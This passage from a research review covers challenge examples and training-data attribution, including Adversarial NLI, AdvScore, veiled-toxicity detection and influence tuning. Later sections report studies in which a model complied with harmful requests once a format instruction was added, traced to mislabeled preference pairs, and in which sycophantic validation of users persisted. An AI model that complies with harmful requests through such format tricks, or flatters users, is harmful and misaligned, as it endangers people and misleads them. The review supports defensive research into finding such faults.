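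Crowdworkers can produce far more examples than experts. Adversarial NLI has about 169,000, while the largest of the ten contrast sets has 994. The smaller number may be enough for a validation set, since Min and colleagues needed only 50 to 100 relevant examples. But a few experts may still miss artifacts that a larger crowd might find by chance.

### Unfair to one model, easy for the next

A test made from one model's mistakes can be unfair to that model. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of examples wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's mistakes, the first scores zero and the second scores 90 percent, though they are equally accurate overall.

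In Adversarial NLI, the round 2 test set was harder for the RoBERTa models that workers had tried to fool than for a BERT model that was weaker on MNLI. The RoBERTa models scored 19.3 percent on the round 2 test set and 90.9 percent on MNLI. The BERT model, trained on SNLI, MNLI and the first round, scored 32.6 percent and 86.3 percent.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with 18 models, mostly using an automatic filter in place of human writers. The filter trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the examples that they classify easily. When the filter used the strongest model, no model scored above 45 percent on the remaining MNLI examples, while most had scored 80 to 90 percent on the full set. The models' ranking depended heavily on which model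 the filter used, and all but the weakest fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Filters that used stronger models also kept more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed.

There is less evidence about human-written examples. Phang and colleagues studied Adversarial NLI and one question-answering dataset, and found that the examples were harder for every model and somewhat harder still for the model the writers had targeted. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to judge how hard a dataset is.

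Collecting examples that target one model is unfair when the aim is to rank models, but reasonable when the aim is to learn why that model fails. The examples may not suit the model's replacement.

Sung and colleagues measured how quickly such examples go out of date. They gave each person and model a skill β, and each question a difficulty θ and a sharpness γ, so that

probability of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

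A question's margin is this probability for a skilled person minus the probability for a skilled model. Their measure, AdvScore, is

margin × (1 + κ)/(1 + δ),

where κ is higher for questions that separate skilled from unskilled answerers, and δ measures disagreement among the best human players. A positive score means that the question is harder for models than for people.

The measure handles ambiguity mainly through the margin. When a question is ambiguous, skill makes little difference to who gets it right, so γ is close to zero. For a person with skill 1, a model with skill 0 and a question of difficulty 0.5, the margin is 0.46 if γ is 2 and 0.025 if γ is 0.1. The explicit penalty, δ, is the average deviation of a set of probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5 and can lower the score by at most a third.

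The team compared four datasets using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe, an earlier set of trivia questions that people wrote against a model, had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Two other sets had negative scores from 2022 onward, meaning that they were easier for models than for people. AdvQA's score fell least and was 0.31 in 2024, against 0.13 for TrickMe. AdvQA's writers worked in 2023 with feedback from models much weaker than GPT-4, which suggests that a question can stay difficult for much better models than the one it was written against. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, so AdvQA may no longer be hard for them.

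### Fooling a model and finding a fault in its data

A model can fail for reasons unrelated to bad training examples. One Adversarial NLI passage describes a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film of the same name that it remade. The hypothesis, written in 2019, gives the title's age as both 41 and 15 years. To predict entailment correctly, the model has to use the current year, subtract twice and interpret a play on words. Influence estimates for this example would still rank some training examples highest, but removing them probably wouldn't improve the model's arithmetic.

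Many of the examples seem to expose gaps in the model's ability. The expert who inspected the confirmed examples judged that 58 percent required reasoning from facts or outside knowledge and 27 percent involved numbers, with some requiring both. The effects of training on Adversarial NLI also suggest that its writers mostly exposed gaps in ability. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on test sets that each target one weakness.

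| Weakness | Accuracy without Adversarial NLI | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about numbers | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Misleading negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Nie and colleagues describe the new data as useful against all three, but for RoBERTa the data made almost no difference to negation or word overlap, the two best-known artifacts in NLI. The 20-round study likewise found no improvement on HANS. Writers may have produced some examples that counter these artifacts, but apparently too few to reduce the model's reliance on them.

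Better evidence of a data fault comes from failures that match a known pattern in the training data. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) examined a small ELECTRA model's mistakes on questions about passages with an added misleading sentence that shared many words with the question. In one example of such a mistake, a model asked where Super Bowl 50 took place answered "Chicago" after someone added the sentence "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." ELECTRA gave exactly the right answer to 45 percent of the questions with a misleading sentence and 75 percent of the others. Chen and Tanrikulu trace the mistakes to the training questions, which crowdworkers often wrote by rephrasing a sentence from the passage. Training on such questions would teach a model to look for the sentence most like the question.

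The DROP contrast set provides similarly suggestive evidence. The experts knew that crowdworkers had usually asked about events in the order the passage mentioned them, so some of their edits changed that order. Other edits added reasoning steps. The model scored only 47.3 on the reordered events, compared with 67.5 on the questions with extra steps, although one might expect the extra steps to be harder. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to rely on the order of events, but neither study checked by removing the suspect training examples and retraining.

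## Experiments that use challenge examples as the validation set

A few studies have built the validation set from examples that a model gets wrong, then traced those mistakes back to the training data. The experiment that best fits this description is on toxic language.

### Disguised offensive posts

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, looked for offensive posts missed by Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Jigsaw and Google. Because Perspective's training data are private, they trained a BERT model to imitate it. They started with 45,000 social media posts that crowdworkers had rated for offensiveness. About 3,000 of these offended some group of people, according to most raters, but on average Perspective scored them no more toxic than random Reddit posts.

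The training set contained 2,000 of these disguised posts, labeled harmless, as Perspective had judged them, along with 8,000 harmless posts and 2,000 openly offensive ones. The trained model recognized 97.2 percent of openly offensive test posts but only 1.2 percent of disguised ones. Han and Tsvetkov then used 100 other disguised posts as the validation set and ranked the training posts by how strongly each one pushed the model toward classifying these 100 as harmless. The table shows how many disguised posts each method found.

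| Ranking method | In the top 500 | In the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100 | 400 |
| Similar internal representations | 162 | 570 |
| Influence functions | 259 | 806 |
| Training loss | 267 | 775 |
| Gradient products (TracIn) | 290 | 961 |

Training loss did about as well as influence functions, even though it doesn't use the validation posts. The labels may explain why. When a training post and a validation post are both labeled "harmless", the product of their last-layer gradients depends on the model's error on each post and the similarity of their representations. Training loss already captures the error on the training post, and the error on the validation post is the same for every training post, so the validation posts can improve the ranking only through similarity.

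Using 20 validation posts instead of 100 made almost no difference. Over five repeats, ranking by gradient products put an average of 289 disguised posts in the top 500. A small set was enough, but the stable results could also mean that the ranking depended little on which posts were in the set. A comparison with unrelated validation posts would have helped show whether it did.

Han and Tsvetkov also changed the labels of the posts that gradient products ranked highest, and retrained the model.

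| Change to the training labels | Disguised posts recognized | Harmless posts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Correct the disguised posts in the top 2,000 | 37.5% | 97.6% |
| Flip every label in the top 2,000 | 51.1% | 87.6% |
| Correct all 2,000 disguised posts | 76.0% | 94.8% |

Flipping every label needs no human reviewer, but it gave the wrong label to 1,039 harmless posts. The retrained model classified 12.4 percent of harmless test posts as offensive, so some of its higher recall probably came from classifying more posts as offensive in general. Using the validation posts to choose which labels to flip still helped. Flipping the 2,000 posts with the highest training loss instead gave worse results on both measures, 41.5 and 85.2 percent.

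Han and Tsvetkov took the 100 validation posts from the existing corpus, using the same filter that had produced the 2,000 mislabeled posts, so the validation posts matched the training errors very closely. People trying to fool the detector would probably produce a more mixed set. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that user reports could supply a small number of examples in practice.

### Misclassified images and user complaints

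In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) drew the validation set from an image classifier's test mistakes. They flipped training labels between similar classes, such as ones and sevens or cats and dogs, then trained the classifier. They scored the training data against half of the misclassified test images and kept the other half to check whether the repair carried over to new mistakes.

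To calculate the scores, they tuned the model on the first half of the mistakes, with a penalty for moving parameters that mattered to the original training data. The score of a training example z is then

log p(z) before tuning − log p(z) after tuning,

where p(z) is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If tuning lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.41, and the example looks harmful because it conflicts with the right answers to the mistakes. A single small tuning step would give essentially the ordinary influence score.

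Tanno and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring training examples fixed more of the held-out mistakes than removing random examples, and did not hurt performance on images the model already got right. The repair became gradually less effective as they used fewer mistakes to calculate the scores.

Another test added random noise to about 12 percent of the training images. The method flagged few of the noisy images, but removing the images it did flag reduced the mistakes more than removing all the noisy ones, which barely helped. The method would have failed this test if the aim had been to find planted errors.

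Sometimes a user knows that something is wrong but can't point to a misclassified example. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a company whose model predicts which customers will leave. A user who sees only a chart of monthly totals may notice that one is too low. The paper's system, Rain, takes this complaint and looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would correct the total. One version first guesses which predictions were wrong, but the guess can be bad because many combinations of wrong predictions would explain the same total. The better version directly estimates each record's influence on the total. When the training data contained many systematic errors, methods that ignored the complaints did badly and in some settings found none of the bad records. This supports using outside evidence of failure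 to find errors that follow a pattern.

### Training on helpful examples

Guo and colleagues used challenge examples to look for helpful training examples instead of harmful ones. They started with a BERT model trained on MNLI and ran ten rounds of correction. In each round, they drew ten validation examples, which they call anchors, from HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut. They then found MNLI training examples that were helpful for those anchors and trained the model for one step on ten of those training examples.

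Accuracy on the HANS test pairs rose by more than 5.8 percentage points on average, about 2.5 points more than from training on the anchors directly. Accuracy did not improve on one of the three kinds of HANS pair, the kind whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. The loss on these pairs fell, but not enough to change the model's answers.

Guo and colleagues also chose helpful examples from data the model had not seen. When the anchors and training pairs both came from HANS, accuracy rose by 5.9 points, 2.8 more than from training on the anchors. When both came from Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, 1.7 more than from training on the anchors. People wrote these anchors, but Guo and colleagues used them to choose new data, not to look for faults in MNLI.

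Their measurements suggest that removing a few harmful examples would have improved performance on HANS very little. For misclassified rearranged pairs, 95 percent of the measured influences were harmful, but the helpful ones were about 25 times as strong on average. One would expect this if thousands of ordinary training pairs each slightly reinforced the shortcut while a few exceptions strongly opposed it.

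It is unclear how much challenge examples add, because ordinary mistakes may help identify many of the same training examples. In the same measurements, Guo and colleagues compared each training pair's average influence on misclassified HANS pairs with its average influence on misclassified MNLI pairs. The correlation was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.67 for the three kinds of HANS pair. These correlations cover only training pairs similar enough to both kinds of mistake to make a shortlist, so the rest of the ranking could differ more.

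Training on the examples that the method picked as helpful had little effect on accuracy for Amazon reviews, where the test reviews came from a different distribution than the training reviews. Guo and colleagues used 50 anchors per round and suspect that these did not represent the test reviews well, because training on the anchors directly had little effect either. This is plausible, but they did not try a more representative set. HANS is a much easier case because the same templates generate the anchors and the test pairs, so a small sample can represent the test pairs well.

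### Influence tuning

If someone already knows which feature is misleading, influence can become part of the training objective. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, pick a probing example from the training data and compare two groups of training examples that have the same label. The first group shares the probing example's misleading feature and the second doesn't. If the model ignores the feature, both groups should have about the same influence on the probing example. The method therefore adds the penalty

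(average influence of the first group − average influence of the second group)²,

where influence is the cosine similarity between two examples' gradients. Training alternates between ordinary steps and steps that reduce this penalty.

The experiments tested the method on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to distinguish short sentences from long ones, but an added opening word matched the right answer for 90 percent of training sentences and half of test sentences. In the second, it had to judge whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but the order of "a" and "the" matched the right answer for 99.7 percent of training sentences and two thirds of test sentences. The table gives test accuracy.

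| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training, which discourages the model from encoding the feature | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| A simpler version that compares internal representations | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary training without the misleading word | 85.0% | – |

Influence tuning requires knowing which training examples have the misleading feature. When this was known for only 5 percent of them, accuracy was 78.2 percent on the first task and 81.7 percent on the second, not counting runs that failed to learn the training data. The method changes how the model learns without changing the data, so it is an alternative to finding and removing bad examples. A challenge set could help discover the misleading feature first.

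### A direction in place of a validation loss

A validation example contains many details unrelated to the fault it is meant to expose. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

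Their method replaces the validation loss with a measure of one trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. It represents the trait as a direction d in the model's internal activity. If a(x) is the activity produced by a validation text x, the strength of the trait is the dot product d · a(x). With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the training example strengthens the trait, the score is

−[gradient of d · a(x)] · H⁻¹g(z).

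This formula still needs a validation text. Kowal and colleagues used the model's own answers that showed the trait most strongly, and it made little difference whether they used one or five. For the answer about revenge, the new method pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The method was tested on four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Removing the examples ranked highest by the new scores and retraining the model reduced the trait more than doing the same with ordinary influence scores. Training on all the insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, but training on only the small share of examples ranked most influential gave a score about ten times as high.

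Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, almost the same as with ordinary influence functions. A rough shortcut that only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training topic was close to the trait but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. On a real dataset of human-written conversations, training on all of it raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the safest 5 percent, as ranked by the shortcut, gave a score of 0.8 with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

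Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extend this idea from one direction to a formula that predicts refusal from 75 internal features. They estimated how each of 200 training pairs would change the formula, then removed pairs that mainly affected unintended features. Training on the remaining pairs gave accuracy up to 4.5 points higher than training on all of them. However, the formula was a poor summary of the model. It predicted whether the model would refuse harmful requests with 67.3 percent accuracy, compared with 62.6 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

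Using a direction reduces the effect of irrelevant details, but someone still has to decide which trait to look for. These experiments also concern broad behavior, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an artifact such as word overlap.

### Prompts written by a language model

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) came close to testing purpose-written challenge examples, but a language model wrote theirs. They studied the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 before and after a stage of training on 378,000 preference pairs. They had noticed that the later version complied with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, whereas the earlier version refused them.

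The language model Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri added format instructions from a list of 12. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the later version complied, and it did so only when the format instruction was present. Fewer than one in 50 met both conditions, so people writing such prompts by hand might also need many attempts.

For each of the 150 prompts, they subtracted the earlier model's internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the later model's harmful answer. The average of these differences, which they call a probe, is a direction that represents the fault. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe. A second ranking came from LESS, a gradient method, with the 150 prompts as its validation set. A third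 came from a language model that rated the toxicity of the answers.

They then changed the data, retrained the model, and tested it on 120 prompts from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 pairs that matched the probe best reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs reduced it by 78 percent, but slightly lowered the model's performance in mathematics. Many of the pairs seemed mislabeled, because the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

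The probe did better than LESS and the toxicity ratings with 30,000 pairs removed, but worse with the smallest number tested. It cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the ratings. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data, and removing every pair with an answer from any of four of them gave the largest reduction, 84 percent. But different ranking methods picked different sets of four.

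Other behaviors that nobody planted have been much harder to remove. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that none of the methods tested, which included language-model ratings, probes and gradient methods, beat random removal for most behaviors. For example, the model kept telling users that their feelings were valid even after the researchers removed 10 percent of the documents, although fewer than 0.2 percent contained the relevant words. The methods did work when the researchers had mixed bad examples into harmless data.

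The post also offers a possible explanation. Most of the assistant-like behaviors reappeared when the researchers trained on only a narrow part of the data. If many parts of a dataset can each produce a behavior, no small group of examples is responsible for it, so even a perfect ranking can't give a reviewer a short list of them to remove. The compliance that Xiao and Aranguri studied may have been easier to reduce because a recognizable group of mislabeled pairs contributed to it.

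### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have asked annotators to write challenge examples specifically to expose bad training data. The closest systems ask people to judge existing examples. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes two. HILDIF shows a user the training examples that most influenced a prediction and asks whether their influence is justified. CINCER asks the user to check both the label of a suspicious new example and the training examples that made it look suspicious.

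A direct test could start with three versions of an NLI training set. The first would have random label errors. The second would have correct labels but a planted artifact, such as the word "today" added to many hypotheses labeled "contradiction". The third would be the original data, with its natural artifacts. The first two versions are necessary because nobody has a complete list of the bad examples in a real dataset, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out.

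For each version, researchers would train a model and collect three validation sets: one written by experts, one written by crowdworkers and one sampled at random from held-out data. The experts and crowdworkers would see the model's answers but not know what the researchers had planted. Other people would check the labels, and each set would have 100 examples after checking. Comparing these sets with a fourth, made of random held-out examples that the model gets wrong, would show whether writing new examples is better than collecting ordinary mistakes. Comparing them with training loss and self-influence, which don't use a validation set, would show how much a validation set adds.

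Each source should supply several sets, perhaps ten, because one expert may notice an artifact that another misses. Crowdworkers or experts could write ten sets of 100 examples in less than 80 hours at the pace of the earlier writing studies. The researchers should also average the influence scores over several training runs, because Karthikeyan K and Søgaard recommend estimating expected influence.

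The first outcome would be precision, the share of the 500 highest-ranked training examples that contain a planted flaw. For the original data, reviewers could judge a mix of flagged and random examples without knowing which were which. But precision would be hard to measure there, because pairs that contribute to an artifact can have correct labels.

The second outcome would be accuracy after retraining. Researchers would remove the flagged examples, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples with the same mix of labels. They would test on ordinary data and on challenge examples from writers who did not contribute to the validation sets, because a model could improve on one writer's favorite trick without relying less on the artifact.

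For the planted artifact, researchers should also count the examples in each validation set that break it, and calculate separate scores from those examples. This would show whether the writers missed the artifact or averaging over the whole set hid it.
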